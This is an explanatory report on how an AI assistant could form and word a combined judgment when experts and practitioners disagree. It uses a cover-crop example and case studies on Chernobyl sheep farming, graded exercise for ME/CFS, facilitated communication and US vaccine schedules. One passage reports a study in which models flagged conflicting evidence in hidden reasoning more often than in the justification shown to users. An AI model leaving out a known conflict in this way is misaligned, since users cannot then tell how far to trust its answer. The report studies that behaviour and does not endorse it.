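# How an AI assistant should report a combined judgment when experts and practitioners disagree

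## What the assistant is asked to do

People ask AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models, some questions on which experts and practitioners already disagree. Researchers who have studied a treatment, a teaching method or a way of farming give one answer, and the people who use it or live with it give another. The assistant can try to form a combined judgment, which is a single answer that takes account of all the sources and states a degree of confidence. Or it can report the disagreement as it stands.

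In an invented case, a grower in a wet valley asks an assistant whether a winter cover crop will raise her next maize yield. (A cover crop is a plant such as rye or clover that farmers sow between harvests, mainly to protect the soil.) Agronomists put the probability at 0.80 based on field trials, while twelve local growers put it at 0.30 based on experience. The disagreement is realistic enough, since real studies of cover crops have found maize gains in some places and losses in others. The assistant cannot tell from the two figures why they differ. The trials may have run on drier land, or the growers may be remembering one bad spring. The grower has to decide by autumn whether to buy seed, so telling her that people disagree will not help her much.

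### Experts and practitioners

Here, an expert is someone whose claim rests on formal study of the question, such as trials, measurement or modelling. A practitioner, such as a nurse, farmer, teacher or patient, is someone whose claim rests on doing the work or living with the condition. In everyday English, people could fairly call a farmer with thirty seasons of experience an expert too. This report uses the narrower definition to sort claims by what supports them, regardless of who is cleverer or more respected.

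Classifications of evidence differ on whether to group patients' experience with nurses'. The systematic review *Describing knowledge encounters in healthcare* puts clinicians' personal experience and patients' experience of illness under one heading, separate from codified knowledge such as journals and textbooks. *Piloting a classification framework for the types of evidence*, which sorts 31 types of evidence used in alcohol policymaking, distinguishes between knowledge gained from personal experience and knowledge gained through continued practice.

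Experiential knowledge is what a person has learned from practice or from living through something, whether or not they can state it fully. The term goes back to the sociologist Thomasina Borkman, who defined it as "the truth learned from personal experience with a phenomenon" (quoted in *Exploring the value of lived experience in a mental health research centre*). "Truth" is too strong a word for an assistant's purposes, because the growers may have drawn the wrong lesson from their seasons. In *Multiple hats, one truth*, an essay on mental health, Fréel, Hajj Assaf and colleagues (2026) describe experiential knowledge as a capacity to interpret direct experience and turn it into something that can inform action, which people do not automatically gain by going through an illness. Scholars still dispute the term, and *Being in a position to know* cites several who find its conceptual basis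 weak.

Experience can also be first-hand or second-hand. *Shaping and shifting schemas on supervised injectable opioid treatment*, a study of two German treatment facilities, borrows a distinction between "embodied" knowledge, which comes from one's own body, and "empathetic" knowledge, which comes from close ties to someone else who has the experience. It also includes what people learn by talking with others and watching them. Twelve growers who agree on 0.30 may therefore have had twelve separate experiences, or they may be repeating one story that spread among them. Swedish health law uses the term "proven experience" for something firmer than either first-hand or second-hand experience. The law doesn't define the term, but according to *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making*, health workers take it to mean, among other things, methods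 that have held up in practice and become accepted.

Tacit knowledge is the part of experiential knowledge that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. A grower may be able to tell from how the soil gives under her boot that it is too wet to sow, but be unable to write a rule that would let a stranger do the same. Because an assistant works mostly from text, it receives tacit knowledge, if at all, as a conclusion without the reasons, such as an estimate of 0.30.

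One person can be both an expert and a practitioner, because the terms describe the basis of a claim. An agronomist, for example, may also farm in the valley. When she says that cover crops fail on this ground, the assistant needs to know whether she bases the claim on her own farming or on her trials. Fréel and colleagues, who are mental health professionals and have lived with mental ill-health, say that holding both kinds of knowledge does not make a person's opinions more valid.

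Fréel and colleagues also argue, without new data, that authority should shift with the question. Their argument fits the example well, because the grower's question combines at least two. Trials can directly address whether cover crops tend to raise maize yields, but her neighbours may know better than anyone whether her ground will dry out in time to clear the cover crop and sow the maize.

### Official positions

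An official position is what an agency, ministry or guideline panel declares or recommends. It often rests on expert evidence, and when it does, it is a good shortcut. But it still differs from the evidence, and an assistant that confuses the two will sometimes make serious mistakes.

One reason is that panels have to say something even where nobody has done the studies. Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *The Semmelweis Framework*, report that 66% of organisations that write medical guidelines use expert opinion, mainly where evidence is lacking. They propose sorting recommendations into four classes:

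- Class I rests on studies that directly compare the options in question.
- Class II rests on comparisons that are indirect, for instance because the patients or the setting differed.
- Class III rests on studies of groups with no comparison group.
- Class IV rests on case reports, reasoning from mechanisms, or the panel's own clinical experience.

Each recommendation in a guideline has its own class. One guideline can contain a Class I recommendation to use a treatment and a Class IV recommendation on when to give it. Class IV advice that comes from clinical experience is practitioner knowledge by the definitions above, no matter who issued the guideline.

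Readers often cannot tell whether a recommendation rests on expert opinion or on studies. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* examined 66 guidelines, of which 32 allowed expert opinion. Of the 1,465 recommendations in those 32, 448 (about 30%) rested on expert opinion or on an evidence level that includes it. Half of the 32 graded opinion and weak studies at the same level, so readers cannot tell them apart by grade alone. *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation*, an appraisal of guidance on scoliosis screening, supports distinguishing expert evidence from expert opinion, but acknowledges that experts are sometimes the main source of evidence.

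An official position can also contradict the evidence. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed a web page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although decades of research support the statement, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). The assertion was still on the updated site in July 2026, according to Funk's *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (2026). Official positions can also be wrong for reasons other than politics. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) wrongly stated that the virus did not travel through the air. Colorado School of Public Health's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* describes how slowly the mistake was corrected.

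These cases are evidence against ranking sources by who publishes them. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a work on reasoning over conflicting search results, comes close to doing that. Its instructions class government sites, the WHO and the CDC as high-credibility, alongside peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets, and class blogs, unverified forums and social media as low. This is a reasonable default, since even after the change one epidemiologist told The Transmitter that most of the CDC's autism pages were accurate and helpful. But the rule would rank the altered page as highly as the research it contradicts, and would put a growers' forum at the bottom regardless of what the growers know.

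### How sources reach the reply

An assistant with web search turns the user's question into search queries, and a retrieval program returns matching pages or passages. The language model then writes one reply from the question and those results, often with links.

Practitioners' accounts can be lost at each stage. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes replies using only discussions on the forum site Reddit. They asked each question three times and compared the 30,000 replies with the threads behind them. Although the tool's selling point is human perspectives, it favoured comments that were already prominent and picked up formal, directive language more readily than personal accounts. The writing stage then removed more of the first-person language, so that "I tried this and it failed" became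 harder to recognise as somebody's experience. Most of the variation between repeated runs came from retrieval, so a user who asks twice may get replies based on different people's comments. Tools that search the whole web may behave differently.

### The possible replies

The assistant can answer the grower in five ways. The examples below show only the form of each reply, and the evidence might not justify any of them.

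| Reply | What the grower might read |
|---|---|
| One verdict | "Yes, a cover crop will probably raise your yield." |
| A verdict with the dissent reported | "Probably yes, going by field trials. Growers in your valley doubt it." |
| A map of positions without a verdict | "Agronomists put the chance at 80%, from trials. Twelve local growers put it at 30%, from experience." |
| A conditional answer | "Probably yes if your field drains by early spring, and probably not if it stays waterlogged." |
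| A question back | "How long does water stand on the field in spring?" |

A single verdict is the easiest reply to act on, but it also hides the most. If the assistant averaged the two figures, it would get 0.55 and tell the grower that the matter is close to a coin toss, which neither group believes. She could not tell from that reply that the groups disagreed.

Adding the dissent takes one more sentence, but models do not reliably add it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) treat picking a side and disclosing the conflict as separate tasks. They gave five models multiple-choice questions they could already answer correctly, each with a document arguing for a wrong answer, and asked for a choice and a short justification. Only about a third of the replies flagged the conflict. For three of the models, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning text,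 which chat products often hide, than in the justification meant for the user. The test measures how often models disclose a conflict, but it set a planted falsehood against a model's own knowledge, so it provides little evidence of how models handle disagreement between two honest groups of people.

A map of positions is less safe than it looks. It leaves the grower with the work she wanted help with, and it can create false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence is not equal. For example, a neutral two-column summary of whether vaccines cause autism would create false balance.

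The conditional answer suits cases where both groups are right about their own circumstances. *From Evidence to Judgment* uses the label "complementary information" for search results that differ by time, region or subgroup but do not contradict each other. The danger is that the assistant will make up a condition because it reconciles everyone. If drainage is not why the trials and the growers differ, a conditional answer based on drainage misleads the grower more than an open disagreement would. Asking her a question first avoids some of this guesswork but delays the advice, so it is worth doing only when her answer could change that advice. The assistant can also give a conditional answer and ask which condition holds. AI developers publish rules for their models that are relevant to this choice.

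### Why standards from democratic theory might apply

Deliberative democracy is the view that public decisions get their legitimacy from open discussion in which people give one another reasons, and that counting votes is not enough. Its tests of good discussion, the deliberative standards, include giving reasons, including those affected, considering all sides fairly and using accurate information. Researchers have turned several of these standards into measures, but meeting them all at scale is hard. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "trilemma" described by the political scientist James Fishkin: political equality, mass inclusion and real deliberation are hard to achieve together. A national vote achieves the first two without the third, while a small citizens' forum deliberates well but leaves out nearly everyone. The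 paper also describes how experts, patients and advocates in the United States reworked the rules for allocating donor kidneys. Doctors and patient groups both praised the results, but the process took 20 years. Many theorists hold that deliberation happens across a whole system of media, courts, legislatures and everyday talk, as Zaghouani (2026) explains in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*. Zaghouani warns that language models may amplify dominant frames and flatten disagreement within this system. An assistant that answers millions of people is part of the system, even when it is replying to one farmer. If it leaves out what growers say, each omission is small, but together they remove a body of testimony from public view. The comparison with democratic deliberation has a limit, since the farmer is making a decision about her own field and nobody is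 voting. She needs a correct answer more than one that represents everybody, so the standards matter in her case mainly where they help the assistant get the answer right or show her how far to trust it.

### From question to reply

The assistant takes five steps between the question and the reply: diagnose, weigh, combine, choose the form, and word it. Diagnosing means finding the conflict type, or why the sources disagree, which might be different conditions, outdated facts, plain error or different values. This step has to come first. If the trials ran on drained land and the growers farm a flood plain, then 0.80 and 0.30 are answers to different questions, and no formula will merge them into a sensible number.

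Next, the assistant weighs how much it can learn from the trials about this valley, and how much it can learn from twelve growers' memories about the effect of a cover crop rather than that year's weather. If the two groups are answering the same question, it can pool their estimates, which means merging several probabilities into one by a stated rule. Sometimes the diagnosis makes weighing unnecessary, and sometimes the assistant finds that it needs to ask the grower for a fact about her field.

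The assistant chooses among the five forms of reply only after that. Wording is a separate step because a reader can still misunderstand a careful judgment. The grower may read "probably" as just over a 50% chance or as near certainty, and buy her seed accordingly.

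## Four disagreements and how they turned out

The grower has to decide before anyone can tell her whether the agronomists or her neighbours are right. In some older disagreements like this one, later evidence has settled at least part of the question. These cases show what an honest report could have told people using only the knowledge available at the time.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and onto other British uplands. The government first said there was no risk to health. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks, and on 24 July it made the ban indefinite. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) counts more than 4 million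 sheep on about 9,000 farms under the first restrictions. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years later.

The arithmetic behind the three-week forecast was sound. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days once they stop taking it in. The ministry had found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) At that rate, the level would fall from 1,500 to about 1,000 after one week and about 450 after three.

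Officials wrongly assumed that the lambs would take in no more caesium. They expected the soil to bind it, as the lowland clay soils that scientists had studied do. But upland soils are mostly acid and peaty. The caesium stayed mobile there, the grass took it up through its roots, and the lambs went on eating it.

The farmers did not know this chemistry either, but they knew their sheep and their land. The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed them in the late 1980s. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on hillside plots and fenced sheep in on each plot. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later abandoned the work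 for the reasons the farmers had given.

Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Farmers who waited as advised found the contamination did not fall as promised, and some lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. The farmers were right about fencing, grazing and the timing of sales, which they knew from long experience.

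The farmers' view of where the caesium came from was less well supported. Many suspected, at least in private, that it came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the coast below their hills. They had some reason to, since a reactor there had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had kept much of what happened secret. The area that stayed contaminated also formed a crescent close to the site. When the farmers asked for measurements from the hilltops before 1986, the ministry sent figures for the coastal strip instead.

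Scientists answered by pointing to the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises as material ages because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. Scientists from the ministry and elsewhere said that this plainly cleared Sellafield. Wynne reports a later admission that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to distrust the scientists' certainty, but the evidence did not show that Sellafield was the main source.

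The 26 years also need careful interpretation, because they measure how long a rule lasted. By August 1990, the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had already fallen by about 90%. The authorities had set the limit for the immediate aftermath of the accident and then kept it without question. When the Food Standards Agency finally estimated the dose to people who ate the most affected lamb, its estimates ranged from less than 0.05 to 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. (A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects likely harm to the body.) Some of the delay had local support. According to Nisbet, the farmers, local officials and scientists who took part in talks favoured continued monitoring for about 20 years, partly because it reassured buyers.

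In June 1986, a farmer who asked how long the ban would last could have had this answer: "About three weeks, if caesium behaves in your soil as it does in lowland clay. Nobody has shown that it does, so I wouldn't hold lambs back based on that date." This answer required no hindsight, because everyone knew that the hills were not clay, and scientists had studied features of peaty soil such as erosion but not how caesium moves in it. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had warned the government at the time. The same report could have passed on the farmers' warnings about grass and fences as reliable, and left the question about Sellafield open until someone measured the hilltops.

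### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

The second disagreement is harder to settle, because patients and researchers were measuring different things. Myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a long-term illness whose symptoms typically get worse after effort, sometimes a day or more later. In graded exercise therapy, a therapist and patient agree on a manageable level of activity and then raise it gradually. The therapy was based on the theory that inactivity and loss of fitness help keep people ill. Many patients said it made them worse.

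The largest test was the PACE trial, which White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2011) reported in *The Lancet*. They randomly assigned 641 patients at British clinics to four groups. All four received specialist medical care, and three also received either graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy or a form of pacing, in which patients plan their activity to stay within their limits.

After a year, patients in the exercise group scored 3.2 points better than those who received specialist care alone on a 33-point fatigue scale, and 9.4 points better on a 100-point scale of physical function. Both improvements exceeded the smallest useful differences the trialists had set, which were 2 and 8 points. Pacing brought no significant benefit on either scale. Serious adverse reactions were rare, at 1% to 2% in every group.

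Patient surveys gave different results. Kindlon (2011), in *Reporting of Harms Associated with Graded Exercise Therapy and Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, combined eight surveys in which 4,338 respondents had tried graded exercise. Of these, 51% said it had worsened their health, though the figure ranged from 28% to 82% across surveys.

Neither source is strong enough to dismiss the other. People who feel harmed have more reason to answer a patient group's survey, and a survey cannot show how they would have fared without the therapy. But the trial could include only people well enough to attend a clinic, and its therapists had training and supervision that an ordinary clinic might lack. Its patients also knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue and function, so hopeful patients may have given better ratings without being much better. On a six-minute walking test,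 a more objective measure, the exercise group improved by 67 metres and the group with specialist care alone improved by 22. That is a real difference, but the exercise group still walked only 379 metres, much less than healthy people usually do.

The argument then moved to how the trialists had counted success. Their original plan required a physical function score of at least 85 for recovery, but their 2013 analysis required only 60. Patients could enter the trial with a score of 65, so someone could get slightly worse on this scale and still meet that part of the definition. In 2016, a tribunal ordered the release of trial data requested by a patient, Alem Matthees. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues then recalculated the recovery rates using a definition close to the original. The trialists also published improvement rates under their original definition of improvement.

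| Result after one year | Graded exercise | Specialist care alone |
|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published in 2011 | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the original plan | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published in 2013 | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, close to the original plan | 4% | 3% |

Exercise still has an advantage of 11 percentage points under the stricter definition of improvement, but almost none under the stricter definition of recovery. The trialists replied that they had changed the main analysis before they looked at the outcome data, and that the original thresholds were too demanding. Their reply answers the charge that they picked thresholds to suit the results, but it does not justify using 60 as the threshold for recovery.

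In 2021, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, reversed its 2007 recommendation of graded exercise for people with mild or moderate illness. Its new guideline told clinicians not to offer programmes that use fixed increases in activity, or any exercise therapy presented as a cure. NICE rated the trial evidence as low or very low in quality, partly because patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated themselves, and partly because many trials had not required participants to have symptoms that worsen after effort, which NICE now treats as essential to the diagnosis. It also gave weight to patients' accounts of harm.

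White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), a large group that includes PACE trialists, listed eight objections in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence in the NICE guideline*. Among other things, they said that NICE had downgraded trials unfairly and misdescribed the therapy, because trial therapists negotiated each increase with the patient and took symptoms into account. Barry, Kelley and colleagues (2024) replied for NICE that the review had followed its usual methods. The trialists have a fair point about diagnosis in PACE itself, since they found similar results among the patients who met other definitions of the illness, but this does not address the lack of blinding.

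No later review has ended the dispute. The review organisation Cochrane concluded in 2019 that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue, but that the evidence on harm was uncertain. It promised a full update but abandoned it in December 2024. The UK government's delivery plan for ME/CFS, published in July 2025, still directs services in England to the 2021 guideline. Researchers and patients still disagree about how often graded exercise causes lasting harm, whether a flexible version would be safer, and how much of the benefit in the trials comes from the way patients rate themselves. PACE's long-term follow-up found that the groups no longer differed after about two and a half years, but this does not help much because many patients had by then received one of the other treatments.

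A good report in 2012 could have said that graded exercise produced a modest average improvement in people well enough to attend a clinic, judged mainly by their own ratings, and that many patients said it had made them worse. It could have told a patient who crashes after effort that the trial average was weak evidence about how she would respond, and that she should not push through a relapse. The evidence did not justify claiming that the therapy harms half of those who try it, or that patients who reported harm were mistaken.

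### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, wrist or arm of a person who cannot speak while that person types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and the education professor Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States around 1990. Teachers, therapists and parents who used it saw people with severe autism type fluent sentences about their thoughts and feelings, though some of these people had never shown that they could read. The facilitators were sincere. They felt the hand move towards the keys, and the messages sometimes surprised them.

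Who was typing is unusually easy to test, because an experimenter can show the two people different things. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 people with autism and nine facilitators at a New York State institution that already used the method. They asked each person with autism to type the names of familiar objects shown in pictures. In some trials the facilitator saw no picture. In others both people saw a picture, either the same one or different ones, and neither could see the other's.

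If the participants had been choosing the answers, the answers should have matched their pictures in every condition. But no correct name appeared when the facilitator had not seen the picture, and when the two saw different pictures, the only correct names were for the facilitator's picture. The facilitators were therefore writing the messages without knowing it.

Defenders of the method objected that formal testing made participants anxious, damaged their trust in the facilitator or exposed word-finding difficulties. Any of these might explain a blank or wrong answer, but none explains why the typed word named an object that only the facilitator had seen. In another early test, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) worked with 21 adolescents with autism and 10 facilitators, and found no unexpected literacy even after 20 hours of training.

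Some later results supported facilitated communication. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) tested 43 students over several weeks and reported that some could pass on a word their facilitator had not seen. Critics attributed this to weak controls against cueing. Systematic reviews by Schlosser and colleagues in 2014 and Hemsley and colleagues in 2018 found no sound evidence that facilitated messages came from the disabled people themselves.

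Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, showed how a facilitator can be wrong about who is producing the messages. They asked volunteers to rest their fingers on another person's and help that person answer yes-or-no questions by sensing small movements. The other person was working with the experimenters and did not hear the questions. The volunteers still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, and they gave the other person over a third of the credit. People can evidently produce an answer with their own muscles and feel that it came from someone else. More experience of facilitating would not correct this, because each fluent message feels like another success.

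The mistake did serious harm. Some facilitated messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and authorities took children from their homes. In one case in Maine, the speech specialist Howard Shane tested a teenager and her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, and found that the typed answers followed what Boynton had seen. Boynton stopped using the method and later campaigned against it. In related methods that are still used, an assistant holds a letterboard while the user points. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) tracked the eyes of nine letterboard users and found that they tended to look at a letter before pointing to it. The researchers took this as a sign that the users were choosing the letters, but they did not run the simple check of giving the user information that the assistant lacked.

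The facilitated messages looked like first-hand accounts by disabled people, who count as practitioners here. An assistant collecting testimony would have counted the facilitators twice if it had treated both their conviction and the messages as evidence.

In 1991, before the controlled tests, a report could have told parents that many facilitators were convinced the child was typing, but that they could not tell by feel who was. It could have suggested that, before relying on a message, parents ask their child about something the facilitator had not seen. By 1994, a report could have given a plain verdict against the method. Neither report would have had grounds to say that a person who cannot speak has nothing to communicate, since the tests examined only who wrote the messages.

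### Childhood vaccines in the United States

The fourth disagreement, between the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics, is still going on, and it does not set experts against practitioners. The two used to publish nearly identical vaccination schedules. The academy is the main professional body for American children's doctors, so its members are practitioners, but it bases its schedule largely on trials, disease records and safety monitoring. Its main claims are therefore expert claims by the definitions used here.

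The two schedules diverged in stages. In May 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew the federal recommendation that healthy children receive COVID-19 vaccines, and the CDC left the choice to parents and doctors. In June, he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel and began appointing replacements. In December, the new panel voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby. The CDC had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, and in January 2026 it cut that number to 11, while the academy kept its broader schedule.

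| Vaccine | CDC, January 2026 | Academy of Pediatrics, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B at birth | Individual decision if the mother tests negative | All healthy newborns, within 24 hours |
| Rotavirus | Individual decision | All infants |
| Influenza | Individual decision | Every year from six months |
| COVID-19 | Individual decision | All children aged 6 to 23 months, and older children at higher risk |

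"Individual decision" means that a family and a clinician discuss whether the child should have the vaccine. Parents can still get it for their child, but the CDC no longer advises it for everyone.

The federal government based its case mainly on a comparison with about 20 other wealthy countries, especially Denmark, which vaccinates all children against fewer diseases. It argued that a shorter schedule would bring the country into line with its peers and help restore public trust. It did not present new trials showing that the vaccines it had moved were unsafe. The comparison is relevant because Denmark's children are generally healthy, but a country's schedule also reflects how common a disease is there, how reliably its clinics find infected mothers, and how much it is willing to pay to avoid hospital stays.

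About 90% of babies infected with hepatitis B at birth develop a chronic infection, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer decades later. Countries that vaccinate only the newborns of infected mothers depend on finding those mothers, and American hospitals sometimes miss a test or lose a result. A dose at birth protects the baby when that happens. Infections among American children fell by about 99% after the country began vaccinating all infants in 1991, which is strong evidence for infant vaccination. It is weaker evidence for vaccinating on the first day, because the 1991 policy also allowed the first dose to come a month or two later. The best argument for vaccinating on the first day is therefore the gaps in testing, which the federal change did not close.

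Early figures suggest that the change also affected babies it was not meant for. *Hepatitis B vaccination at birth drops for babies of infected mothers* (Simpson, 2026) summarises a nationwide study in which newborn vaccination had fallen to 65.6% by June 2026. The CDC still wanted babies of infected mothers vaccinated at birth, but their vaccination rate fell from 97–98% to 93.9%. The researchers linked the fall to vaccine hesitancy as well as to the changing recommendations, so the figures do not show how much of it the CDC caused.

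The evidence on the other vaccines varies. Before rotavirus vaccination began in 2006, the virus put between 55,000 and 70,000 young American children in hospital each year, but few of them died. Almost everyone accepts that the vaccine prevents most of those stays, so the dispute is about whether that justifies recommending it for everyone. Influenza killed 280 American children in the 2024–25 season. Among those who were old enough for the vaccine and had a known vaccination status, about nine in ten were not fully vaccinated. That figure can make the vaccine look more effective than it is, because about half of all American children had not had it either.

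The federal position is strongest on COVID-19. Most children now have some immunity from past infection, and several countries with good health systems do not offer the vaccine to healthy children. The academy replies that children under two are hospitalized with the disease more often than older children, and that many under two have never been exposed to the virus.

The CDC's altered statement on autism is a different kind of divergence, because no difference in national circumstances or values could justify it. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who were not. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis in the two groups, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). In August 2026, Kennedy was still making claims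 about autism and vaccination that FactCheck.org disputed (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*).

The legal position has also been unstable. A federal court blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving on the advisory panel, and the administration argued its appeal in October 2026, according to news summaries on Viral Truths, a vaccine information site. States were also suing over the vaccine decisions. So an assistant answering a parent in 2026 had to check both the date and the content of any federal page.

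For a parent who had tested negative for hepatitis B, a good report in early 2026 could have said, "The paediatricians' academy advises a hepatitis B dose within a day of birth, and the research supports it as protection against missed infections. The CDC now leaves the decision to you and your doctor, a change it made without new evidence that the dose is harmful." The report could also have said that countries with good data have made different choices about vaccinating healthy children against COVID-19. Treating every item on the vaccine schedule as equally settled or equally open would have misled the parent.

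### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, promising that the website's chatbot would give "simple answers only from official government sources". The chatbot is a working example of an assistant that chooses its evidence by publisher. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and epidemiologist, asked it 37 questions for CBS News about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

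Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that despite the restriction, the chatbot contradicted President Trump's August claim that the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children. It said that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians, that CDC materials had described protecting children against 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The count of 14 matches the schedule from before January 2026, so the chatbot may have relied on an older page. Government archives hold decades of sound work, and a chatbot that draws on them can give a better answer than the current leadership would.

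Which page the chatbot finds then matters a lot. On autism, the CDC's altered page contradicts older official material. A rule that admits only official sources gives no reason to prefer the older material, and it excludes the academy's schedule and most of the independent research that could settle the question. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026) reports vaccine scientist Paul Offit's view that America.gov gives false and biased information about vaccines. This is an advocacy group's summary of one critic's opinion, which is weaker evidence than a set of recorded answers.

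Whoever runs a chatbot can also change which questions it will answer. On its first day, America.gov said that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. A day later it replied to the same question that it did not comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. Legum found that it answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon and was answering similar questions again by the evening. Neither episode concerned health, but a parent who asks about vaccines and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the reason is weak evidence or a new setting.

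### Why the cases cannot show how often practitioners are right

The farmers were right about sheep and grass, the patients were at least partly right about exercise, and the facilitators were wrong. These outcomes don't show how often practitioners are right, because the disputes weren't chosen at random. Scholars wrote about them because they were dramatic or taught a lesson, and scholars rarely write about a farmer who wrongly doubts a sound forecast.

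A made-up calculation shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that practitioners and experts clash 1,000 times and that the practitioners turn out to be right in 200 cases. Scholars write up one in ten of those vindications, which makes 20 articles. They write up one in a hundred of the other 800 cases, which makes 8. A reader of all 28 articles would find the practitioners right 71% of the time, although the true figure is 20%. In general:

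odds in the literature = true odds × (share of vindications written up ÷ share of failures written up)

Here the true odds are 0.25 and the ratio is 10, so the odds in the literature are 2.5. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we can't calculate the true rate from the published cases. The bias can also run the other way. Facilitated communication is famous among psychologists who study pseudoscience, and a reader who started with their books would read mostly about practitioners who fooled themselves.

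Retellings can also make a story neater. In *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, a paper on expertise and AI governance, Waldman states that the Cumbrian farmers correctly predicted years of contamination, perhaps a decade, and that the physicists were wrong. Yet one Welsh farmer whom Nisbet quotes said that they "were told, and presumed" that it would be over within weeks or months. The strongest evidence for the farmers' knowledge concerns fences, grass and markets, rather than how long the contamination would last. Language models learn from retellings as well as original studies, so an assistant may have learned the neater story and may apply it when another farmer disagrees with a scientist.

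A fairer count would choose the disputes before anyone knew how they ended. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) came closer to this in *A Decade of Reversal*. They reviewed ten years of original articles in *The New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. The evidence went against the practice in 146 (40%), supported it in 138 (38%), and was inconclusive in the rest. These figures still don't measure how often practitioners are right, because many established practices began with earlier studies or official advice, and researchers tend to test the practices they already doubt.

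The assistant therefore can't judge the twelve growers in the wet valley by the Cumbrian farmers' success or the facilitators' failure. It would learn more from comparing the growers' past predictions for their own fields with the actual harvests than from all four cases.

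## Finding out what the two sides disagree about

The right reply depends on the type of conflict. The dispute in Cumbria was largely about soil, so "It depends on your soil" would have been a good reply to a sheep farmer. The facilitators were simply wrong, and no conditional answer of that kind would have helped a parent whose child's messages came from the facilitator.

### Six reasons why sources conflict

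Sources may describe different populations or conditions. *Cover crops support the climate change mitigation potential of agroecosystems*, which models a typical European rotation, reports that the effect on the next maize crop depends heavily on the species and on how the farmer manages the land. It cites a gain of 8.0% even under conventional farming with intensive tillage. By contrast, NASA's *Midwest Farmers Using Cover Crops Take Small Yield Hit* describes a satellite study of six states in which maize yields were 5.5% lower on fields with at least three years of cover crops than on similar fields without them. Its lead author, Jillian Deines, contrasted working farms with tightly controlled plots, and said that farmers had expressed similar views: "many things need to go just right to avoid yield impacts". Where conditions explain the conflict, the assistant should give a conditional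 answer.

The two sides may also measure different outcomes. The PACE trial reported average scores, while the patient surveys counted people who said they had got worse. An average can improve while some patients get worse, so the assistant should report both results.

Different definitions are easy to miss when both sides use the same word. PACE's recovery rate for graded exercise fell sharply under the stricter definition. In the Midwest study, a field "with cover crops" had at least three years of them, while a grower may be thinking of a single winter. The assistant should say which definition each figure is based on.

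If one source is outdated, the assistant should give the current answer and its date. But a newer source is better only if the facts have changed or somebody has learned more. For example, the CDC's altered statement on autism is newer than most of the research it contradicts.

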